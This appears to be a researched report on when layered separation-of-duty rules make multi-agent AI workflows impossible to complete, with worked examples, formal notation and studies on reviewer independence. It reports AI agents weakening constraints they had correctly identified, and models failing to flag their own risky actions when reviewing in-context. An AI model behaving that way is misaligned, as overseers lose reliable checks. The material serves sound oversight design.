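# When safety rules for multi-agent workflows make tasks impossible to complete

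## How sensible rules add up to an impossible task

A workflow is a piece of work that an organisation has divided into steps, such as writing a change to a program, reviewing it and releasing it to customers, with rules about who may do them. The participants now include people and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through tasks with little supervision. The rules come in two forms. An authorization list names who may do a given step. A constraint limits how several steps may be shared among participants, for example by forbidding the writer of a change to review it. Each rule can be reasonable while the whole set leaves no permitted way to finish the work. Someone then has to break a rule, change one or abandon the task.

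The smallest interesting case is a team of two with three steps that three different people must do. For example, Ana and Ben maintain a program, and a policy requires different people to write, review and release each change. There are eight ways to divide three steps between two people, and each gives one person at least two steps. No team of two would knowingly adopt this policy, but it is easy to adopt in pieces because it is equivalent to three rules about pairs of steps: the writer does not review, the reviewer does not release, and the writer does not release. Ana and Ben can follow any two of these rules. If Ana writes and releases while Ben reviews, for instance, they break only the last. Whichever rule is added third makes the task impossible, and the person who adds it has no reason to think it stricter than the other two.

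This problem can arise with a single person on the code-hosting site GitHub. A project there can require approvals before anyone merges a proposed change, called a pull request. GitHub's agent, Copilot, writes pull requests on demand. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that the approval of the developer who asked for the work does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. That rule is sensible, since the person who requested a change is close to being its author. But a developer who works alone and turns on required approvals has no other person to approve Copilot's pull requests.

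### Separation of duty

All of these rules are instances of separation of duty, a constraint that forbids one participant from doing all of a given group of steps. Crampton (2004), in *On the Satisfiability of Constraints in Workflow Systems*, gives the everyday example of a cheque that needs two signatures. Auditors want the rule because fraud then also takes two people, who must first agree to commit it. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, add that this protection is weaker when the two people are closely connected. Close relatives collude more easily than strangers, so a rule against fraud should also exclude pairs with a conflict of interest.

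Security engineers have a further reason to divide powers, which applies even when everyone is honest. An attacker who takes over one participant then gains only that participant's powers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by the cyber agencies of five countries, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then both modify contracts and approve payments. If the organisation had split those two powers between agents with separate credentials, the same break-in would have given the attacker only one of them.

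Separation of duty is far older than computers, and computer scientists adopted it early. Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among their design principles in 1975, crediting Roger Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. The usual reference for business systems is a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while companies cared more about keeping their records correct, and that separation of duty was one of the two main ways to do that. In their purchasing example, different people authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. The paper drew enough attention to prompt a workshop that October, whose proceedings are NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity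 Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Separation of duty is now a standard requirement. It is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US catalogue of security controls better known as SP 800-53. According to the text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must identify and document the duties it wants to separate, and define access authorizations that support the separation. The control does not require the organisation to check that the available staff can still do the work once those duties are separated.

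A separation-of-duty rule forbids certain ways of dividing the steps among agents and never allows new ones. Adding rules can therefore only shrink the set of permitted assignments, and the wording of a single rule doesn't show how many assignments remain.

### Why the rules pile up

Rules for agent workflows come from several teams. The engineering team wants someone other than the author to review code. The security team wants release credentials kept away from whoever writes the code, compliance wants a named human to sign off, and an AI safety team may want a different model to check each agent's output. Each team can test its own rule and find it workable, but no team is responsible for the combined set.

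The official guidance that contains the procurement scenario also tells organisations to build overlapping layers of security rather than rely on a single mechanism. Among other things, the agencies recommend separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy. They say several agents should approve moderate-stakes actions, and a human should also approve high-stakes ones. They address some of these items to developers and others to the vendors and operators who deploy the agents, so different people may well implement them. If an organisation applied them all and let no participant hold two of the jobs, one high-stakes action would require at least six agents and a human. The agencies do not prescribe this arrangement, but it results when each team interprets its own item strictly.

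AC-5 comes closest to requiring a view of the whole. According to the discussion text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, organisations consider "the entirety of systems and system components" when they develop policy on separation of duties. But the concern there is that one person might collect too many powers across several systems. The text does not mention the opposite mistake, in which no one retains enough power to finish the task. NIST is preparing versions of the catalogue for AI, including one for multi-agent systems, under the title *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026). So far it has circulated an outline for predictive AI only, so teams that run several agents must work out for themselves how AC-5 applies.

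The people these rules require are scarce. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined about 25,000 pull requests that agents wrote between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single person both reviewed the agent's work and added changes to it. Including cases where one person reviewed the work without changing it, a single person handled 88.7%. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent-written pull requests each, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), although a few very active projects account for most of that average.

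A second study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), compared agents' pull requests with human ones. In the average project, 34.5% of agent-written pull requests had no human review, and in another 40.1% the only human reviewer was the author. About three quarters therefore had no independent human reviewer, against roughly half of human-written ones. These figures describe habits in open-source projects, and many of those projects could presumably have found a second reviewer if a rule had required one; Raida and Hou found that one-person oversight was the most common pattern even in large projects. Still, the figures give an idea of how much work would stop if an organisation required teams that now work this way to involve two or three humans.

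One response is to relax the rule. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's own approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files. Six months earlier, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced an option to drop a different human approval, the one needed before automated tests run on Copilot's changes, because waiting for it slowed developers down. Administrators make both changes openly and in advance, and can reverse them. Whether either is a good change depends on what the original approval was protecting, and in particular on whether an agent's approval is independent of the work it approves.

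### Three failures that look alike

Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben. All three are allowed to write and review, but only Chloe is allowed to release, and the team still wants a different person to do each step. A change has passed review, but nobody present is allowed to release it. At least three things could have gone wrong.

Chloe may have left the company without anyone replacing her on the authorization list. In that case the change never had a valid assignment, which is a way to give each step one authorized participant without breaking any constraint. The workflow is unsatisfiable, and every later change will halt at the same point. Waiting or starting again won't help, so the team has to change the rules or the authorization list.

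Which of those two it should change depends on a distinction that Crampton draws. He asks first whether anyone could meet the constraints, and then whether they can be met with the authorizations the organisation has actually given. A workflow fails the first test if one rule requires different people for two steps and another requires the same person, and hiring more people won't fix that. It fails the second if, for instance, nobody is authorized to do one of the steps, which a new authorization would fix. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2013), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, describe a way to tell the two apart before a workflow goes into use. An analyst imagines as many participants as there are steps, authorizes each of them for everything, and looks for a valid assignment. If there is none, the constraints are at fault. If there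 is one, repeating the test with fewer participants gives the smallest team that could ever do the job, which is three people for Ana and Ben's original policy.

A step that nobody is authorized to do is easy to spot, but a workflow can be unsatisfiable even when every step has somebody authorized to do it. Wang and Li describe how a university submits a grant proposal. Four different people must prepare the proposal, draw up the budget, check the regulations and review the accounts. The budget clerk must come from the proposer's department, and the reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the proposer. If the university's only regulation expert is married to the proposer, the university cannot submit the proposal, even though she is authorized to check the regulations.

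Suppose instead that Chloe is at her desk, but she wrote the change. Ana could have written it and Ben reviewed it, or the other way round, with Chloe releasing it. Once Chloe had written it, no one was left who could release it. This is a stuck workflow, a running task that could have been finished but no longer can be because of choices already made, even though no one broke a rule. The team has to go back and have someone else write the change. The rules don't need to change, and more reviewers would not help. In future, before the system that assigns steps gives one to Chloe, it should check that the remaining steps can still be completed.

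The remaining possibility is that Ana wrote the change, Ben reviewed it, and Chloe is on holiday. The work so far fits a valid assignment. Waiting does work in this case, if the team has time, and so does using a deputy who was on the authorization list before Chloe left. Wang and Li use the term "resiliency" for a workflow's ability to finish without some of its participants, and they point out that it depends on having several valid assignments. But having several isn't enough if they all need the same person, and both of the valid assignments for this team need Chloe.

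An administrator who sees only a halted task is likely to treat all three alike. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (Dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes the usual choice as either granting someone an extra permission, which departs from the intended policy, or cancelling the task, which stops the business. An extra permission may be reasonable for a single absence. But if the workflow is unsatisfiable, every task needs that permission, and the rule is no longer enforced in practice.

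### From nuisance to formal problem

Researchers studied this question long before language models could be assigned steps in a workflow. In their survey, Dos Santos and Ranise date the first work to a 1997 paper by Elisa Bertino and colleagues. In a fuller treatment in 1999, Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri expressed the rules as clauses in a logic program and gave an algorithm that assigns people and roles to steps without breaking any rule. The algorithm handled only workflows whose steps run one after another, and its running time could grow exponentially.

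In a 2004 report, Crampton allowed steps to run in parallel and reduced many kinds of rule to one form, a relation that must hold between the people who do two steps, such as "different from" or "senior to". He observed that most earlier research had concentrated on enforcing rules while a task was running, and he first asked whether the rules could be met at all. In a 2005 paper he used that question to check whether a half-finished task can still be completed. His method was to treat each finished step as though only the person who did it had ever been authorized for it, then check again whether a valid assignment exists.

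Wang and Li named this question the workflow satisfiability problem in a 2007 report, which became their 2010 journal article. They proved that it is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every input, even when the only rules are that certain pairs of steps need different people. They also showed that for simple rules like these, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of steps, which is small in practice. This second result made the problem look worth working on, and by mid-2017 the survey had found 78 relevant papers. Little in this work depends on the participants being human. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo already allowed for software agents carrying out steps, though under a person's control.

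An organisation that gives consequential work to agents needs to know which oversight rules it can enforce without routine overrides. An override is a deliberate exception that lets a step go ahead although a rule forbids it. If a set of rules is unsatisfiable, every task completed under it must have involved an override or a breach. If every valid assignment depends on one person, the rules will pass a check for satisfiability, but no task can be completed within them while that person is ill.

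## Writing the rules down so that they can be checked

Most organisations write their oversight rules in prose, either in a policy document or in their agents' instructions. Nobody can calculate from prose whether the rules leave a way to finish the work. Prose rules also lose force as agents pass them along. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined workflows in which one agent reaches a finding and another acts on it, and found that agents repeatedly weakened constraints they had identified correctly. In one of its examples, an agent must send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security review, and the approval is missing.

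Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government teams to list all of an agent's rules and build the constraints into its decision logic, so that the agent cannot bypass approvals. Building constraints in requires a more exact form than prose, such as the one used in research on workflow satisfiability.

### Steps, participants and valid assignments

Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2013), in *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, describe a workflow by four things, written together as (S, U, A, C):

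- S is the set of steps.
- U is the set of participants.
- A gives each step s its authorization list A(s), the participants who may do it.
- C is the set of constraints.

An assignment is a function π from S to U that gives each step s exactly one participant, π(s). An assignment is authorized if π(s) is in A(s) for every step s, and valid if it is authorized and satisfies every constraint in C. The workflow satisfiability problem is to find a valid assignment or show that none exists.

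In general, a constraint is a pair (T, Θ), where T is the group of steps it covers and Θ is the set of permitted ways to assign those steps. Even the rule that two steps need different participants permits 20 combinations when there are five participants, so researchers use a short formula for each common type of rule instead of listing Θ in full.

The rest of this report uses a small software release as its example. The release is invented, but all its rules have counterparts in published guidance or working systems. It involves two humans, h1 and h2, and three AI agents, a1, a2 and b1. Agents a1 and a2 run on the same language model, model A, while b1 runs on model B. This section counts a1 and a2 as two participants. Whether they are separate enough to check each other is discussed in the next section.

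| Step | What happens | Authorization list |
|---|---|---|
| request | a human asks for a change | h1, h2 |
| write | an agent writes the code | a1, a2 |
| code review | someone checks that the code works | a1, a2, b1 |
| security review | someone checks that the code is safe | b1, h2 |
| approve | a human agrees to the release | h1, h2 |
| deploy | an agent puts the new code into service | a1, a2 |

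The lists alone permit 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 assignments.

Many written policies are rules about who is on an authorization list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that no agent carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval, so only humans are on the list for the approve step. The agencies also recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorized roles, and regular checks of that registry against the agents that are running. An organisation that keeps such a registry already has most of A in a form a program can read. GitHub administrators who let Copilot's approval count towards the required number are adding an agent to an authorization list.

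### Rules about sharing steps

The simplest constraints compare the participants who do two steps. Separation of duty is written (s, s′, ≠), meaning that different participants must do s and s′. The opposite rule, binding of duty, is written (s, s′, =) and requires the same participant for both. The release example starts with three separation rules:

- (write, code review, ≠): the writer does not review the code.
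- (request, approve, ≠): the requester does not approve the release.
- (write, deploy, ≠): the writer does not deploy the code.

GitHub applies a version of the rule about requesters when it does not count the approval of whoever asked Copilot for a change. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart to the rule about deployment. L3M is an agent runtime from Amazon, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. In one arrangement it supports, one agent builds a program and only a different agent can run it. If an attacker plants an instruction in the builder, the resulting code still needs a separate hand-off before it can run.

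These three rules reduce the 96 assignments to 16. Either a1 or a2 writes the code, and the other must then deploy it. The code reviewer can be b1 or the agent that deploys the code, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways to fill the write, code review and deploy steps. The two humans can divide the request and approve steps in two ways, and either b1 or h2 can do the security review, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments.

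Binding of duty suits work that depends on context, such as having the agent that wrote a change also fix the problems a reviewer finds. But Cohen and colleagues suggest that the smallest unsatisfiable workflow may be two steps that need the same participant when nobody is authorized to do both. In the release example, a rule binding the write step to the security review would be impossible to satisfy for this reason.

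L3M's general principle is stricter than a separation constraint. No party that *can* author an effect may also authorize it, even if someone else wrote the change. The constraint (write, code review, ≠) lets a1 review a2's code. Under L3M's principle, neither agent could review code, because both can write it, so b1 would be the only reviewer. Security engineers call this stricter rule static separation of duty. An organisation can express it without a constraint, by editing A so that no participant is on both the write list and the code review list.

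Rules about larger groups of steps are often written as counting constraints of the form (t_l, t_r, T), which require each participant to do either none of the steps in T or between t_l and t_r of them. Crampton and colleagues showed in 2013 that this form covers many familiar requirements. Separation of two steps is (1, 1, {s, s′}), binding is (2, 2, {s, s′}), and (1, t, T) caps the number of steps in T that one participant may do. In the release example, a cap of two steps across the whole workflow, (1, 2, S), would exclude none of the 16 valid assignments, but a cap of one would exclude all of them because the workflow has six steps and only five participants.

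Writing a rule this way exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss in prose. "The same person must not write, review and release a change" could mean that nobody may do all three steps (1, 2, T) or that nobody may do more than one (1, 1, T). Ana and Ben could divide the steps in eight ways, of which the first reading allows six and the second allows none. Software can now do some of this translation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such tools, including one that extracts logical rules from policy documents, and cautions that the resulting checks are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. Someone who knows the rule's purpose should therefore read both the sentence and the formula.

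Some policies concern how many different participants are involved rather than how many steps each performs, such as the cyber agencies' advice that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. If two approvals are needed, an analyst can write two approval steps and require different participants to perform them. For larger groups, *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (2019) describes at-least and at-most constraints, which limit how many different participants a group of steps involves. A cap on each participant's steps cannot replace these constraints. If four sensitive steps must involve at least three participants, a cap of two is too weak because two participants could do two steps each, while a cap of one is too strong because it would require four participants.

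All the constraints so far are user-independent, meaning they depend only on which steps share a participant. Formally, an assignment that satisfies such a constraint still satisfies it after any permutation of the participants, such as swapping a1 and h2 wherever they appear. *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* suggests that most constraints useful in practice are user-independent, including all those in the American standard for role-based access control. Such rules are easy to maintain because if h2 leaves and a new employee takes over, only the authorization lists change. The lists are not user-independent, because they name particular participants.

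### Rules about kinds of participant

Agents have made another kind of rule more important. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A team that uses both the reviewer and the coding agent may want assurance that they won't share the same blind spots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends checking which agents share a base model and considering a more diverse set, especially when a language model does the evaluating.

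"The reviewer must run on a different model" is a class constraint. To write one, an analyst first sorts every participant into exactly one class. In the release example, a1 and a2 form one class and b1 another. The humans can share a class or have one each, since it makes no difference here. In *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints*, Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues (2015) write (s, s′, ~) when two steps need participants from the same class and (s, s′, ≁) when they need participants from different classes. The rule about models is therefore (write, code review, ≁).

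This rule is not user-independent. An assignment in which a1 writes and b1 reviews satisfies it, but after swapping b1 with a2, the writer and the reviewer run on the same model. The rule still holds when whole classes are swapped. If every agent on model A changed places with an agent on model B, the writer and reviewer would still run on different models. Crampton and colleagues call constraints with this property class-independent.

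Class constraints can be combined with ordinary ones. In the 2015 paper's purchasing example, two different people from the same department must place an order and acknowledge receipt of the goods. This rule needs both (s, s′, ≠) and (s, s′, ~). Classes can also nest, as departments do within faculties. Agents can naturally be grouped by model and then by the company that developed the model, so a rule requiring different developers automatically requires different models. A policy might instead group agents by model for one rule and by the team that runs them for another. These groupings don't nest if a team runs several models and other teams run some of the same ones. The notation can still express both rules, but the paper's results on how quickly a computer can check them cover only nested groupings.

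The choice of steps matters as much as the choice of classes. Suppose the policy is that "a reviewer" must run on a different model from the writer. The release has two reviews, so the policy may mean that at least one of the reviewers must differ. Cohen and colleagues express such rules as constraints between two groups of steps, which hold if at least one pair of steps, one from each group, meets the condition. The looser rule would be ({write}, {code review, security review}, ≁). It would exclude none of the 16 assignments, because neither of the possible security reviewers runs on model A.

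A few rules need an ordering of the participants. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012), whoever approves an expenses claim must be senior to whoever prepared it. The paper rejects the alternative of authorizing only the most senior person to approve claims, as needlessly limiting and a heavy burden on that person. In a very small team, the seniority rule may still leave only one person able to approve. If h1 were senior to h2 and the release's approver had to be senior to its requester, h1 would have to approve every release.

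### Four more rules for the release

Suppose now that the organisation tightens the release process by adding four rules, one at a time.

| Rule added | Notation | Valid assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| Base rules only | | 16 |
| The code reviewer runs on a different model from the writer | (write, code review, ≁) | 8 |
| The security reviewer differs from the code reviewer | (code review, security review, ≠) | 4 |
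| The approver differs from the security reviewer | (security review, approve, ≠) | 2 |
| The security reviewer differs from the requester | (request, security review, ≠) | 0 |

The different-model rule follows the advice of Reid and colleagues. Before this rule was added, the code reviewer could be b1 or whichever of a1 and a2 had not written the code. Now only b1 can review it, which halves the number of valid assignments. The original rule that the writer does not review is now redundant, since participants on different models are always different participants.

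The rule separating the two reviews applies the cyber agencies' recommendation to overlap layers of security, because two checks by one reviewer protect less than checks by two. Agent b1 is already the only possible code reviewer, so h2 must do every security review. This removes the choice between b1 and h2 and halves the number again.

Separating the approver from the security reviewer extends the agencies' advice on human approval, because someone who has already passed a change as its reviewer adds little by approving it. Since h2 does the security review, h1 must approve. The base rule separating requester and approver then means that h2 must make the request. Two assignments remain:

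- h2 requests, a1 writes, b1 reviews the code, h2 reviews security, h1 approves and a2 deploys.
- h2 requests, a2 writes, b1 reviews the code, h2 reviews security, h1 approves and a1 deploys.

The process still works at this point, although h1 can no longer request a change. In both remaining assignments, h2 reviews the security of a change that h2 requested. The reason for discounting a requester's approval seems to apply equally to a requester's security review. Adding a rule against such reviews removes both assignments and makes the workflow unsatisfiable.

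The last rule isn't especially strict. If the organisation had added it directly to the base rules, it would have left 12 of the 16 assignments, whereas the different-model rule would have left only 8. The authorization lists also look fine, with at least two names for every step.

This is the same impossibility that Ana and Ben faced. The request, security review and approve steps now need three different participants, and only humans may request and approve. Agent b1 could have done the security review, but the different-model rule requires b1 for the code review, and another rule forbids b1 from doing both. A rule about language models therefore helps cause the impossibility, even though it doesn't refer to the requester or the approver. Choosing which rule to change is a separate problem, and the best one to change is not necessarily the last one added.

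### What the notation leaves out

In this notation each step happens once, and Crampton and colleagues' 2013 definition explicitly excludes loops. Loops are common in software development, because a reviewer objects, the writer revises and the reviewer looks again. When GitHub introduced Copilot approvals, it announced that pushing new commits to an approved pull request would cancel Copilot's approval, just as it would a human's, so the review has to happen again. An analyst can approximate a loop by writing out a fixed number of rounds as separate steps, but must then decide how the rules apply to the added steps. Suppose a1 writes the first version of the release and a2 revises it. If the deployer must differ from everyone who wrote part of the change, nobody can deploy it. A binding constraint between the original writing and the revision would avoid this.

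Branches cause a different problem, because the definition assumes that every step in S takes place. If only some changes need a security review, the organisation has two workflows and should check both. Without the security review, the three added rules that mention it no longer apply, and the release has four valid assignments. Routine changes could then be released but more sensitive ones could not, and a team that tested its rules only on routine changes would not notice the problem.

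With agents, the branches may not be known in advance. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, and chooses its tools as results come in. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and the second route discloses data to another party. The cyber agencies recommend explicit control flows that limit what an agent can plan, which would give a checker a fixed set of steps. A less restrictive option is to fix only the consequential steps, such as approval and deployment, and let the agent choose the steps between them.

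The standard model also assumes that the order of steps doesn't affect whether an assignment satisfies the constraints, and that the authorization lists are fixed. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) states both assumptions. A rule that nobody may edit the code after reading the security report doesn't fit the model, because it depends on the order of events. Fixed lists are awkward for systems in which agents create other agents. An L3M agent can start child agents and give them some of its own authority, so U and A can change during a task, and an earlier check may no longer hold.

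Each check also covers only a single run of the workflow. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer over a given period. A counting constraint can limit how many reviews h2 does for one release, but not how many h2 does in a week. Every release in a week could have a valid assignment even though h2 has time to review only half of them.

Finally, an assignment records who does each step, not how they do it. It can show that h1 approved and a2 deployed, but not that a2 deployed the version h1 approved. L3M deals with this in one setting by tying a human's approval of a build file to a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, so that any later edit cancels the approval. The quality of a review is harder to secure, because the assignment is equally valid whether h1 reads every line or approves every release within seconds. Reid and colleagues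 describe how repeated approval requests wear down a reviewer's attention until approval becomes a reflex. They suggest adding known bad outputs to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

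## Deciding which agents count as separate participants

The effect of a separation rule depends on what counts as a separate participant. This is rarely in doubt for people, but someone has to decide it for agents. In the release example, a1 and a2 run on the same model, and the counts so far include them as two participants. If they count as one, nobody can release anything even under the three base rules, because only a1 and a2 may write or deploy code and the writer may not deploy it. If every new session counts as a new participant, the rule has no effect, because a1 can write the code and then deploy it from a fresh session.

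### Five possible criteria

An organisation could count two agents as separate when they differ in context, credentials, model, developer or responsible human. These criteria protect against different failures.

A reviewer with a separate context does not see the writer's conversation, so it is less likely to carry over the writer's assumptions. This is the easiest criterion to meet, since anyone can open a new session. Separate credentials limit the damage from a break-in. Zhou and Zhang note that two tasks can share a model and still differ in identity and permissions. Some of the systems they survey give delegated agents signed credentials that can narrow but not widen the permissions passed on.

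Requiring the writing and reviewing agents to use different models protects against shared mistakes. Requiring models from different developers may protect more, since one company's models are likely to share more of their training. Requiring a different person to be responsible for each agent protects against fraud, since someone who instructs both could commit it without an accomplice.

To compare the effects of the criteria, suppose that each agent in the release has its own credentials, that different companies developed models A and B, and that h1 runs a1 and b1 while h2 runs a2. The table applies each criterion to every rule that requires different participants, but leaves the rule about different models unchanged.

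| Agents are separate if they differ in | Valid assignments, three base rules | Valid assignments, all seven rules |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 48 | 8 |
| Credentials | 16 | 0 |
| Responsible human | 12 | 0 |
| Model | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 0 | 0 |

Counting each session as a separate participant makes the release possible under all seven rules, but only because b1 does both the code review and the security review, in two sessions. The organisation would meet its rule about separate reviews by having one model read the change twice. Starting a second copy of b1 with its own credentials would also produce eight valid assignments, for the same reason. The figure for responsible humans depends on who runs which agent, and would be zero if h1 ran both a1 and a2.

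An organisation can use different criteria for different rules. Separating writing code from deploying it mainly limits the damage from a break-in, so separate credentials may be enough. Code review is supposed to catch mistakes, so the reviewer's model matters more. The organisation can list every agent with its own credentials as a participant, then add class constraints on the model or responsible human where a rule's purpose calls for them.

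### Alternative holders and required holders

Adding an agent to a system does not necessarily add a check. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how many participants it takes to bring about an outcome in three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that require authority, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. The participants were human users, the agents doing the work and any models that reviewed requests. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which groups of participants could bring about each outcome, keeping only groups in which every member was necessary. An outcome's required participation is the size of the smallest such group.

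Codex has two approval modes, one that refers certain requests to the user and one that refers them to a reviewing model. In both modes 597 of the outcomes are possible, and 279 of those need two participants, so the average number of participants per possible outcome is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467. In Full Access mode all 599 outcomes are possible and none needs a second participant. Full Access therefore adds only two outcomes to what the system can do, but it raises the share of outcomes the agent can achieve alone from 53% to 100%.

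Gemini CLI can add review by a model to confirmation by the user. In its default mode, 552 outcomes are possible and the user must confirm 473 of them, so an outcome requires an average of 1.857 participants. Turning on model review adds a required participant to all but 11 outcomes and raises the average to 2.837, but the same 552 outcomes remain possible. OpenCode's Plan and Build modes allow the same 537 outcomes, and a single participant can bring about any of them, even though Plan is intended mainly for planning and Build for making changes.

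Chen and colleagues also score each participant by averaging over all 599 outcomes. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two others, and 0 if it cannot help. The main Codex agent scores 0.764 in the approval modes and 1.000 in Full Access. It can start more agents that inherit its permissions. Each new agent gets the same score, and the main agent's score does not fall. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, because the new agents are alternative holders of the same authority. A required reviewer has the opposite effect, which they call authority separation. In the Gemini mode that asks for almost no human confirmation, adding model review cuts the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450.

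Both effects appear in the release example. Suppose the organisation starts a3, a third agent on model A, and authorises it for everything a1 may do. Under the base rules, the number of valid assignments rises from 16 to 72, but the smallest group that can complete a release still has four participants. The different-model rule, which halved the number of valid assignments, raises the size of the smallest group to five because b1 must now take part. An analyst can count valid assignments to judge how easily work can proceed, but needs the size of the smallest group to see how many parties must cooperate.

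Even that number can mislead, because Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however independent or careful it is. They acknowledge this as a limitation. With model review on, the Gemini mode that requires almost no human confirmation averages 1.993, compared with 1.857 for the default mode without model review, in which a human confirms 473 outcomes. Whether the mode with model review is also safer depends on how often the reviewing model would miss the working model's mistakes.

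### What a fresh context achieves

Models seem to judge their own actions less leniently in a fresh context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge actions from four coding and tool-use datasets. The models failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when they judged them in the conversation where they had taken them than when they judged the same actions in a new context. Merely telling a model that an action was its own did not produce this bias. Developers who test a monitoring agent only on prepared examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions in use.

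A fresh session may do little to help a model find errors in its own work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and ran 900 review sessions on them. One measure was F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Reviews in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, and reviews by the same model in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. These results are compatible with those of Khullar and colleagues, since a new session may make a model more willing to criticise but cannot give it knowledge it lacks.

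Reviewers might also favour their own work, although this is hard to measure because a strong model's output may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality and treats only the difference as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter test, checking whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more than it would prefer an equally wrong answer from a similar model.

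Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by using a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selections they were scoring. When the selections were matched in quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship had no such effect, but the difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Either way, hiding the author's identity from a reviewing agent is a sensible precaution, and it does not reduce the number of valid assignments.

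### How often different models make the same mistake

Different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one. Random choice would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

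Requiring a different developer removes only a small part of this overlap. After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern has continued, a rule requiring different developers protects less as models improve. The developer may still matter in other ways. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, including one that adjusted for the quality of the answers.

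The overlap also weakens rules that require several agents to approve an action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Confidence doesn't reliably reveal these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that both sides made most of their shared errors with high confidence, though this finding is based on only about a dozen questions.

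Results for LLM-written programs are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They combined the programs by majority vote and measured the gain in reliability as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 27% for three programs from the same model and 44% for three from a mix of models. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%. Varying the prompt style made little difference, so giving two copies of a model different instructions probably does not make them independent reviewers.

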